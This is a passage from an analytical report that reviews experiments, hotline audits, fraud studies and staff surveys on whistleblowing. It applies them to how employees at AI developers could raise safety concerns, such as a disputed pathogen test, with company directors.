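A recorded share of 24 percent gives 0.04 ÷ 0.8, or 5 percent, which is correct.

The formula is exact only on average. The number of false yes answers will usually differ from 19 by a few, and the formula magnifies that difference. More noise protects employees better but makes the estimate less accurate, as the table shows for 100 people with 5 true cases.

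| Chance of turning a no into a yes | Expected number of yes answers | Chance that a given yes is true | Typical error in the estimated number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 34% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 21% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 10% | 10 |

With a noise level of 0.2, the typical error in a survey of 100 people is as large as the true number of cases, so the survey could easily show no problem. With 2,000 people and the same true rate, the typical error falls to about one percentage point. The directors could then tell 5 percent from zero, and a repeat survey would reveal any large change.

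The computer has to add the noise. In an older method, called randomised response, each respondent uses a private randomising device, such as a coin toss, to decide whether to answer truthfully or say yes regardless. An employee who fears the consequences of a yes can ignore the coin and say no. According to Chassang and Zehnder, this method is therefore no better in theory than asking directly. In their laboratory experiments, people did not follow the theory closely at first but came closer to it when they could learn from how others had behaved. They concluded that organisations cannot rely on randomised response, while noise added by the system improves a survey even after people have learned how it works. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, also found more reporting with added noise in a field test at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer.

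Employees have to believe that the company keeps no copy of their original answers. Staff at an AI developer may be harder to convince than most, because they know how easily software can store data. An outside vendor could run the survey and delete each original answer immediately, and the company could let employees inspect the code. The method also assumes that managers would not punish everyone whose recorded answer is yes. That assumption seems safe when 24 of 100 employees have a recorded yes, but less safe in a team of four.

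The method does not suit the researcher's warning about the pathogen test. Suppose the company asked the six people who knew about the test whether they doubted the result. Even if none of them did, the system would have a 74 percent chance of recording at least one yes. If only the researcher had doubts, the directors would see two yes answers on average, compared with about one if nobody did, and six people are too few to tell the difference reliably. Six yes answers would be informative, because chance would almost never produce them, but a channel that works only when everyone agrees is of little use to a lone specialist.

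Directors would also need her reasons. A yes does not tell them that her colleagues gave the model too little time and too few tools, and they cannot order a better test without knowing that. To protect a written warning in the same way, the company would have to invent false warnings detailed enough to fool a manager who knew the test. The directors would then have to investigate those as well, or keep a list of which ones were false, and anyone who obtained that list could identify the real one.

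## Experiments on reporters and on directors

Experiments can test some of this theory because researchers can observe wrongdoing that nobody reports, whereas a company's records show only the cases somebody raised. But participants usually imagine a case or play a game for small sums, so they risk much less than an employee who bypasses a manager.

### Who runs the hotline

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets audit committees decide how a listed company's anonymous hotline works. An outside vendor might seem safer for employees because its staff don't work for the people being reported. *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions* (Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, 2009) tested whether stronger protection of this kind makes people more willing to report a fraud anonymously.

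The researchers' first experiment compared a hotline that had strong safeguards, including an outside operator, to a weaker one that the company ran itself. To their surprise, participants were more willing to use the weaker one. Because the two hotlines differed in several ways, a second experiment changed only who ran the hotline. Participants again preferred the in-house version.

They may have expected colleagues to understand the problem better or act on it faster. The researcher in the pathogen example could reasonably worry that a vendor's operator would garble her criticism of a biology test. But later research found that lower-tier employees were more willing to report when an outsider ran the channel. Other witnesses made these employees less willing to report, and an outside channel weakened that effect. Six people knew about the pathogen test, so each could wait for another to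 speak.

Because the results are so mixed, a company can't assume that hiring a vendor will bring in more reports. It may still want a vendor so that managers don't read reports first, but neither experiment measured that benefit.

An anonymous channel can also draw reports away from other channels. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, found that people were less likely to report through channels that required their name when an anonymous one was available. Directors might then receive more warnings in total but fewer from people they can contact with questions. This matters more for a disputed safety test than for a forged invoice, because directors will probably have more questions about the test.

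All these experiments measured what people said they would do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers have long worried that hypothetical cases and student participants don't predict real whistleblowing, but have rarely tested this. The comparisons between hotlines may therefore still be useful. The stated willingness to report is harder to trust, because participants responding to a hypothetical case don't risk losing their jobs.

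### Random noise in a survey of garment workers

González Torres and colleagues surveyed workers who had more at stake, because the questions were about their own supervisors. The researchers worked with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know more about how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university research institute telephoned 2,245 workers from 112 teams at two factories, outside working hours. They asked whether a supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed the worker in the past year.

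The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. About half answered directly. For the rest, the system changed a fifth of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained that this would protect anyone who reported a problem. The researchers discarded 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure, and one more because the worker was under 18.

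The table compares the two methods with what the company would have learned from its own reporting channels. To estimate this, the researchers asked workers who reported harassment in the direct survey whether they had already reported it inside the factory.

| Type of harassment | Reported through the factory's channels | Reported when asked directly | Estimated from answers with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
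| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Managers who judged the problem by complaints made through the factory's channels would have learned of only between a sixth and just over a quarter of the harassment detected by the survey with added noise.

González Torres and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of 290 percent for physical harassment, 271 percent for sexual harassment and 45 percent for threats. The first two figures are larger than those calculated from the table and the third is smaller, mainly because the researchers used a smaller comparison group, the roughly 400 workers who got the most ordinary version of the survey. Only about six of these workers reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment, so one or two more reports would have changed both percentages considerably. The increase in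 percentage points, between 4.4 and 4.8 for all three types, is more reliable and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some didn't ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither method clearly increased reporting by itself, though there were signs that they helped when combined with noise. An AI developer that simply removed names from a staff survey might therefore learn little more than before.

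The researchers could not check individual complaints, so some of the additional reports may have been false. But the noise did not change workers' answers to an unrelated question that everyone answered directly, which suggests it had not just confused them or made them say yes to everything. The workers were talking to an independent institute, which had promised to give senior management only combined results. Staff at an AI developer might trust a survey less if their own personnel department ran it.

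If one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, the estimated chance that a second did was only 8 percent. For threats, it was 17 percent. These estimates cover only the team members who took the relevant versions of the survey, typically about seven per team. Even so, a company that waited for a second complaint before acting would miss most cases. A board that wanted several employees to confirm a safety concern might make the same mistake, although people who worked on the same test can at least check one another's evidence.

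### Protection, false reports and distrust

A channel that brings in more reports is useful only if the people who receive them respond. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) studied both reporting and the response to reports in a laboratory experiment at the University of Hamburg with 648 participants, nearly all students. The two main versions of the experiment had 120 participants each.

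Participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. In each round, an employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed a bystander. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could report a violation to a prosecutor, truthfully or not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. An employer who was caught paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer, who also knew about any report, could dismiss the employee and hire a replacement.

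Half the employees were more productive than the replacement and half were less productive. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all the less productive ones, whether or not they had reported. They also dismissed 30 percent of the more productive employees who had reported, compared with 1 percent of those who had kept quiet. Employers lost 10 points by dismissing a more productive employee, so some participants gave up points to punish a person who had reported them. Even in a game, the employer's interest in keeping a productive employee did not always prevent retaliation. A company relies on the same interest when it says it needs a talented researcher too much to ever dismiss her for raising a concern.

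In the second version, nobody could dismiss an employee who had filed a report, whether or not the report was true. A third version protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the report.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
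| Less productive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

In one experiment, protecting employees who made any report made them much more willing to report real misbehaviour, but less productive employees also made false reports to keep their jobs. Prosecutors then investigated fewer reports, so 38 percent of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29 percent without protection. Protection also did not reduce how often employers misbehaved.

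The prosecutors' caution made financial sense. When the employer had misbehaved, a prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. When the employer had not, investigating cost 20 points and doing nothing cost none. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, investigating is worthwhile for the prosecutor when

−10*p* − 20 × (1 − *p*) > −20*p*,

that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71 percent of reports were true, just enough to justify an investigation. With protection for any report, only 58 percent were, so a prosecutor who cared only about points would have ignored all of them. The prosecutors who investigated 65 percent may have wanted to help the bystander, or may have overestimated how many reports were true.

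False reports don't fully explain why prosecutors investigated less often when employees were protected. When employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed the report, false reports became rare and 76 percent of reports were true. Prosecutors still investigated only 79 percent of them, a smaller share than when there was no protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports whenever they know the reporter is protected. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that stricter protection eased the problem. In the 2020 version, stricter protection produced more accurate reports but did not increase the share of misbehaviour that prosecutors detected.

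Mechtenberg and colleagues also tried a version in which a replacement was no better than a less productive employee, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. As in the main experiment, protection for any report increased both true and false reports, and prosecutors investigated about 65 percent of them. But employers with less productive employees misbehaved in 32 percent of rounds with protection and 50 percent without it. Protection may therefore deter misbehaviour in some workplaces, even if it did not in the main experiment.

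A real law would probably produce fewer false reports than the experiment did. In the Hamburg game, reporting guaranteed the employee's job for that round. Under SB 53, an AI developer can still dismiss an employee who reports if it proves that it would have dismissed her anyway for independent reasons, so an employee who expects a bad review gains much less by inventing a concern. She also has to describe the concern in enough detail to persuade a specialist, while the students only had to choose whether to report.

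The effect on the recipient is more worrying for a board-level channel. Directors who believe that some employees raise safety concerns to protect their jobs may give less weight to all such concerns, including the researcher's. They could reduce this risk by keeping a record of how many past concerns proved justified, which the prosecutors had to guess.

Anonymity may also harm a team. In another laboratory experiment, an employee could report a manager's embezzlement, and the two then played a game that rewarded trust. The results suggested that protection could deter wrongdoing but also damage cooperation, because employees had more difficulty showing that they were trustworthy. At an AI developer, a manager who doesn't know which of six testers wrote to the board may start to keep information from all of them.

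### How directors treat an anonymous report

The Hamburg prosecutors were students, and a director who receives a report about executives he works with may behave differently. One published experiment tested this directly, but its results are no longer usable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described a study in which 83 experienced audit committee members each considered an allegation that senior executives had misreported the company's finances. The allegation was either anonymous or from a named person, and it posed either a high or a low threat to the member's own reputation.

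Hunton and Rose reported that directors found allegations less credible, and assigned fewer resources to investigating them, when the allegations were anonymous or threatened the director's own reputation. If true, this would be a serious problem for anonymous channels, because directors would be least inclined to investigate the reports that most needed their attention.

The *Journal of Management Studies* retracted the paper in 2015. An investigation by Bentley University, James Hunton's former employer, had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton had generated the data for the study of committee members, and when asked, he did not provide evidence that they were genuine. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), his co-author Jacob Rose asked for the retraction because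 he no longer had confidence in any data Hunton had collected.

Because the paper was retracted, its experiment provides no evidence about whether directors trust anonymous reports. Its claim may still circulate, since the publisher promoted the paper with a press release in 2010 and the press covered it.

*Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012) describes a similar experiment with 79 chief audit executives and their deputies, who run companies' internal audit departments. They assessed anonymous or named reports of financial misconduct. Some reports alleged that the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, for which the audit department might be blamed, while others alleged that the wrongdoer had bypassed the controls. This design separates distrust of anonymity from a wish to avoid blame. But audit executives are full-time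 employees who know how to investigate, so a separate experiment on part-time directors is still needed.

Directors may find anonymous reports harder to use because they can't judge an unknown reporter's competence, and can't ask her anything unless the channel carries messages both ways. The threat to reputation is also plausible at an AI developer. Directors who approved a launch after reading "Biology testing complete" would have to admit that they had relied on a weak test. A new experiment could give directors the researcher's report with or without her name, and tell half of them that they had already approved the launch.

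None of the experiments on employees described above compared a director with a manager as the recipient of a report. Gao and Brink (2017), in *Whistleblowing studies in accounting research*, list the recipient's characteristics among five factors that influence whistleblowing. Kaplan and colleagues varied who operated the hotline, and Mechtenberg and colleagues gave employees only an outside prosecutor to report to. There is therefore little direct experimental support for the central claim made for a board-level channel, that employees will tell a director what they would not tell an executive.

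### When an investigation can't settle the question

The students in Hamburg knew whether their employer had broken the rule, and the garment workers knew what their supervisor had done to them. The researcher in the pathogen example knows that a test was short but not whether the model is dangerous. If she is wrong about the danger, she has made an honest mistake, unlike the less productive employees who lied to keep their jobs. The Hamburg experiment does not show whether protecting reporters would lead to more honest mistakes.

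An investigation would also be less conclusive for directors than it was in the Hamburg game, where a negative finding ended the matter. Suppose a report has a 71 percent chance of being right, as in the game without protection, and the directors ask a specialist who is right 75 percent of the time. If the specialist agrees with the report, the chance that it is right rises to about 88 percent. If the specialist disagrees, the chance falls only to about 45 percent.

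Directors, however, have reason to investigate at much lower odds than the prosecutors did. The two-thirds threshold came from the points at stake for the prosecutor. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model were 100 times the expense of a second biology test, the test would be worthwhile whenever it had more than a 1 percent chance of preventing that release. It would then be worth investigating many mistaken reports to find one correct one. But this holds only if directors count the harm to other people. A prosecutor who ignored real misbehaviour lost 20 points while the bystander lost 70, and a director deciding whether to delay a launch may similarly think more about a dispute with the chief executive than about people outside the company.

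An AI developer could study whether staff would take a technical disagreement to the board by giving them a realistic account of a disputed test and randomly assigning each employee a manager, a compliance officer or an independent director to report to. Specialists who did not know who each report was addressed to could then rate how much of the evidence it contained, and the developer could compare the ratings for reports to directors with the rest.

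## Hotline records, test reports and retaliation cases

A concern cannot reach a director through a hotline if employees cannot file a report. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the hotlines of large American companies by trying to use them. A fifth of the companies had a hotline fault that made reporting harder, and about a tenth of the test reports got no timely answer.

### Broken links and wrong numbers

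An earlier version of the paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the test in detail. Soltes chose 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed ones. He called their hotlines and followed the web links in their codes of conduct. He met at least one obstacle at 49 companies. He could not test another 19, because some companies show their hotline details only to staff who log in.

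Most of the 53 obstacles were on the web. The most common, which he met 20 times, was a link to the hotline vendor's general page. The vendor told callers to ask their own company for the right address, which an employee who wants to stay anonymous can't easily do. His messages to four email addresses bounced, and two phone lines were dead. One company's email line was described as anonymous but accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the phone said he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

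These faults occurred even though two specialist vendors ran more than 90 percent of the web hotlines. Soltes suspects that many lines worked at first but that nobody maintained them.

He also sent companies four made-up inquiries, about a possible bribe, delayed invoices, a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally and a manager who favoured staff who drank with clients. Of the 638 inquiries in his results, companies closed 64 without an answer or left them unanswered for two weeks. The first reply took under five days on average. This record is better than sceptics would expect and counts against the claim that most companies set up hotlines only to protect themselves in court.

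Most companies replied by asking for more information, and Soltes stopped there, partly because his university's lawyers worried about misleading the companies, so his test doesn't show whether they would have investigated. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home-security company, who found that employees had called its hotline at least seven times in two years about the same theft scheme, but nobody had investigated properly. The manager put the loss at more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept it to $7,000.

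The answers were also inconsistent. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school. The forty-six companies that ruled on this without asking for more facts split almost evenly between yes and no. Some companies called the delayed invoices fraud and others ordinary cash management, while two referred them to the local personnel manager. If compliance staff disagree this much about the use of a car park, directors have little reason to assume that those staff will all recognise a serious flaw in a biology test.

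### Why directors should test their own line

Outsiders are unlikely to find these faults for the board. Soltes notes that an auditor's usual duties do not include checking whether a hotline works, and that regulators have not historically checked either. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* reports that 244 companies that file with the SEC have disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness since 2008. That count excludes companies that did not notice the problem or did not disclose it.

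Directors can also learn more from a test than Soltes could, because he saw only what an employee making a report would see. A director could ask an outside specialist to file a made-up warning that a safety test was too short, then compare the original with what reaches the board committee and see who held the report, how long they held it and what they changed. The vice-president's slide in the pathogen example would have failed such a test.

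The test should include the telephone line. Soltes planned to file some of his inquiries by telephone, but dropped the plan after operators in a pilot wrote down the same report very differently. Two of his calls to one company's line disconnected, after 11 and 13 minutes, both while the operator was looking for the PIN he would need to follow up. He couldn't tell whether this was a coincidence. An operator who writes down a technical warning badly can weaken it as much as a manager who rewords it, even if the operator has no stake in the launch.

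A few tests can show that staff often stop reports, but may miss it if they do so only occasionally. If staff stop one report in four, the chance that ten test reports all get through is about 6 percent, so ten successes would be reassuring. If they stop one in ten, the chance is about 35 percent. The tests should therefore concentrate on the reports that staff have most reason to stop, such as those that question a senior executive's decision.

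Once employees know about testing, someone may mistake a real warning for a test. Directors can reduce this risk by telling the staff involved about each test as soon as it ends and by requiring them to treat every report as real until then. They also have to avoid accusing actual colleagues. Soltes worded his inquiries as questions about what would be acceptable, which made an investigation less likely.

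### What arrives on a working hotline

NAVEX, the vendor that Anthropic uses for anonymous reports, publishes yearly benchmarks from its clients. According to Soltes, the median client received 1.4 reports per 100 employees in 2016, and 58 percent of reports were anonymous. Workplace matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 72 percent of reports, and 2 percent concerned accounting and auditing, the subjects for which Congress required listed companies to open these channels.

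At those rates, an AI developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 70 reports a year, including about 50 on workplace matters and one or two on accounting. The researcher's warning would reach people who spend most of their time on other kinds of complaint. Directors would also learn very little about safety from the total, because it could rise in a year when safety concerns stopped altogether. These figures are ten years old and come from NAVEX, which sells hotlines but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the share of workplace complaints.

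CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described an older study of nearly 200,000 reports from 500 organisations. Another vendor, The Network, took part in the study. Almost two-thirds of the people who filed reports had not told a manager first. About 65 percent of reports were serious enough to investigate, and 46 percent led to some action.

This suggests that many employees use a hotline to bypass their managers. But the study covered only people who used the hotline. An employee who told her manager and was satisfied with the answer had no reason to file a report, so the figures can't show how most employees raise concerns. "Some action" is also a rough measure of whether a report was correct, since a company may change a procedure after a mistaken complaint or do nothing about a correct one.

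### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and what share of them employees are willing to report. Directors of a company with 40 problems receive 10 reports if employees report a quarter of them. Directors of a company with only 20 problems receive 15 if employees report three-quarters.

Some executives nevertheless want as few hotline reports as possible. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch write that compliance officers told them many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

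Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX supplied the data, which covered 2004 to 2017 and excluded names and the text of the reports. Companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements.

The professors' *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version that covered just over 900 companies. The figures compare companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies vary.

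| Period after the reports | Fewer pending lawsuits | Lower total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Three years | 6.9% | 20.4% |

The effect on lawsuits is small. A company that would otherwise face 25 lawsuits in the next year would face about 24. The measured effect on settlements is larger, but a few very expensive cases can make up most of the total.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, and they found no sign that heavier hotline use went with more reports to regulators. This suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly reflect the number of problems, so directors have good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news by itself.

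It is much less clear that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. Companies with heavily used hotlines also tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used theirs less. Careful managers may encourage employees to speak and also avoid the conduct that leads to lawsuits. If so, a careless company would gain little by advertising its hotline. A vendor could test this by promoting the hotline at randomly chosen client sites and comparing outcomes there with those at the other sites.

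NAVEX, which sells hotlines, ignores the distinction in its marketing. *Hotlines & Headlines* tells prospective customers that internal whistleblowing systems can cut negative press by up to 46 percent and reduce fines by millions of dollars.

Slightly better evidence of an effect comes from complaints that reached the government. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that faced whistleblowing allegations with others that did not. Misreporting fell at the accused companies relative to the others and stayed lower for at least two years. The comparison group helps rule out changes that affected every company. But employees are most likely to complain when misreporting is unusually bad, so it might have fallen anyway. The companies also knew the government had the complaint, so the study provides little evidence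 of what a report to a director would achieve.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of a hotline's success at an AI developer. A hotline that doesn't change that number could still be worth having if one report stopped the release of a dangerous model. Directors could learn more by comparing the hotline's reports with a staff survey that adds random noise to the answers, much as the researchers did at the Bangladeshi garment factories.

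### Who exposed large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, asked who brought the largest American corporate frauds to light. The October 2009 version of the paper covers 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at companies with more than $750 million in assets. For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles and credited whoever started the chain of events that exposed it. In the Enron case they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

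People outside the company's management and board, including ordinary employees, exposed 142 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of these, slightly more than financial analysts with 24 or the media with 22. Auditors exposed 16 and the SEC exposed 10. Employees did well because they came across the evidence through their work, while people outside the company had to search for it. The researcher likewise noticed the weak test because testing is her job.

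Management or the board disclosed the other 74 frauds, about a third of the total. These cases matter most for a board-level channel, but the count does not show how many began with an employee telling a director. Any that did would be credited to the company rather than the employee. The sample also excludes frauds that directors stopped before shareholders had a reason to sue. The study is therefore only weak evidence about whether telling the board works, although it is strong evidence that employees know about frauds.

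Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led employees to expose more frauds. Of the externally revealed cases, employees exposed 21 of 114 from before the act and 5 of 38 from after it. These numbers are too small to show that the employees' share really fell. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because a successful internal hotline would reduce the number of employees who had to go outside the company.

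Financial rewards seem to have made a clearer difference to whether employees expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, and these rewards are available particularly often in health care. Employees exposed 7 of 17 health-care frauds but only 19 of 135 in other industries. An employee who tells a director about a weak safety test can't expect such a reward.

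### What happened to the employees

The study's best-known finding is that in 14 of the 17 cases with named employees (82 percent), the employee lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly reduced. In another 10 cases the employees stayed anonymous, which suggests that they expected similar treatment.

One of the 14 is George Galatis, the engineer who objected to Millstone's handling of spent fuel. His colleagues shunned him, and he said he would not do it again. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America.

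Two of the other cases look less like retaliation. Weston Smith, a vice-president at HealthSouth, was sentenced to 27 months in prison for his part in the fraud. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG, left soon after forcing it to reveal its problems. Without these two, the share would still be 12 out of 15, or 80 percent. The unclear order of events is a more serious problem. Several of the employees sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether their companies had dismissed them for raising the matter internally or whether they had exposed the fraud because they were angry about losing their jobs.

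The 82 percent figure also covers only people whose disclosures became public during a major scandal. An employee who told a director, saw the problem fixed and kept her job would not be among the 17. The figure is evidence that exposing a large fraud was often ruinous, but it does not measure the researcher's risk in writing to a board committee.

A hotline tip at the chemical company Chemours led to the departures of its chief executive and finance chief, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). It also led to federal investigations and a shareholder lawsuit. The directors presumably heard about the tip, since a company rarely loses both executives without its board's involvement. But Chemours is one company, and the complaint concerned finance rather than safety.

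### Is it riskier to report inside the company?

The researcher might decide against using an internal channel after seeing two figures from AIWI. In December 2025, AIWI wrote that 95 percent of retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally. A month later, it cited research that put the share at over 90 percent under federal whistleblower laws, and added that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

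The second figure comes from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Its *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* announced a study in which Stephen Kohn, a founding partner, and members of his staff examined eight years of retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. AIWI does not give the number of cases behind the 95 percent figure or the period they cover.

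Even if both figures are accurate, they do not show that reporting internally is riskier. Suppose 1,000 employees report a concern, 950 to their company first and 50 straight to a regulator. If companies retaliate against one in ten of each group, internal reporters will make up 95 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both routes are equally risky.

To compare the risks, one also needs the share of all reporters who go inside first. If *r* is the internal reporters' share of retaliation cases and *b* is their share of all reporters, the risk of reporting inside divided by the risk of going straight outside is

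*r* ÷ (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*.

The table shows how much the answer depends on *b*.

| Share of all reporters who go inside first | Relative risk if they are 90% of cases | Relative risk if they are 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 83% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With the same 95 percent of cases, reporting inside could be six times as risky as going outside or only a fifth as risky.

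The first two rows use real figures. AIWI reports that 75 percent of insiders in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, and Soltes cites a 2018 SEC figure of 83 percent for people who reported to the commission. Both shares cover only people who eventually went to the SEC. They leave out people who reported only internally, who can still bring a retaliation case under Sarbanes-Oxley. Comparing these shares directly with the 95 percent would therefore make internal reporting look considerably more dangerous than it may be. The true share of reporters who go inside first is probably higher, perhaps high enough to make the difference in risk disappear or reverse.

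There is still good reason to think internal reporting can be riskier. A company can't punish an employee for an anonymous report to a regulator that it never hears about, but it learns from an internal report that somebody has complained. The percentages don't measure how much this adds to the risk.

They are better evidence for another conclusion that Kohn and his co-authors draw, that Congress should extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only inside their company, whom the Supreme Court excluded in *Digital Realty*. This argument requires that many internal reporters suffer retaliation, but not that each faces a higher risk. Whistleblower Network News' *Internal Whistleblowers Make Up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* notes that Kohn chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which is campaigning for the change. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, though that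 does not make the count wrong.

According to AIWI, the center also advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. That advice does depend on whether reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. A study to support it would need to compare employees with similarly serious concerns who reported internally first with those who went straight to a regulator, and count those who suffered no retaliation as well as those who sued. It would also need to separate named from anonymous reports, because an employee might give her name to her manager but not to the SEC, which would mix the effect of anonymity with that of the channel. Neither AIWI nor the law firm's announcement provides such a comparison, and neither do the studies of hotlines and frauds above.

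To assess a board-level channel, researchers would also need to separate internal reports by recipient, because writing to an independent director may carry a different risk from telling a manager. A large company could do part of this with its own records. It could match each named reporter with colleagues of the same grade and past performance who had reported nothing, then check two years later who had left, lost responsibilities or received lower ratings. An outside researcher should do the matching, because otherwise the company would have to give its personnel department a list of everyone who had complained.

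## Surveys and evaluations of reporting programmes

Hotline records and court cases leave out employees who kept quiet. Surveys can reach some of them, but there is little public evidence from AI developers. Much more is available from England's National Health Service (NHS), where about 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up Guardians hear staff concerns in confidence and can take them to directors.

### What AI employees expect

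According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many of the insiders the group interviewed did not trust their company's reporting system. They suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked.

AIWI does not explain how it found the insiders. People who agree to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do, although the most frightened employees may not talk to AIWI at all. The interviews therefore show that some insiders have these fears, but not how common they are. AIWI had an "okay" impression of the system at one company, which it did not name.

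A ban on retaliation will do little to reassure an employee who expects subtle consequences. If the researcher in the pathogen example reported her concern and her colleagues then planned the next biology test without her, she would struggle to prove that they excluded her because of the report.

AIWI has since tried to collect better evidence through an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. They cover the concerns employees could raise, what stops employees from speaking up, which channels they could use and how companies assess the concerns they receive. In June 2026, AIWI was promising a report on its survey page but had posted no results there.

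Anonymity makes it hard to check that respondents work at these companies. AIWI therefore asks questions that only staff should be able to answer, and it monitors how respondents move through the survey. But it also promises not to collect metadata, and a record of those movements is metadata. AI researchers are likely to notice the contradiction, and some may decline to take the survey because of it.

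AIWI does not plan to compare companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer. The results could therefore show that distrust is common, but not whether employees are more willing to speak at a company where they can write to a director.

### Fear and futility

Employees in other industries have described similar worries. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some time kept a concern from their superiors. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively and that this would damage relationships they valued. Rules against demotion don't remove this fear, because a company can't control how colleagues feel about a researcher who reports a concern.

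Other employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. The NHS asks its staff separately whether they feel safe speaking up and whether they expect it to change anything, which helps to tell the two problems apart. *Annual Report April 2025* (National Guardian's Office, 2026) gives the answers from the 2025 staff survey.

| Type of concern | Staff who felt safe raising it | Staff who trusted their organisation to act |
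|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

At least 15 percent of staff therefore felt safe reporting unsafe care but did not trust their organisation to act on a report. A more anonymous channel would not help them. A route to directors might help, because directors can overrule a manager who ignores a concern, but only if employees find out what the directors did.

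### How guardians reach the board

The guardian role was created in response to a scandal at Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals or community services) where patients suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry under Robert Francis found that the trust had often ignored its workers' concerns, and it blamed the board above all for failing to listen. Francis then reviewed how the NHS treats staff who speak up, and in 2015 he proposed a guardian for every trust. Trusts began to introduce the role in October 2016.

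*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) describes how guardians support people with concerns, make sure somebody responds and try to remove whatever stops other staff from speaking. Guardians offer a route outside line management and the personnel department, and they connect workers with senior managers and the board. One executive director and one non-executive director in each trust share responsibility for the system. Guardians also report to the board, though most reports contain only the figures that the National Guardian's Office requires.

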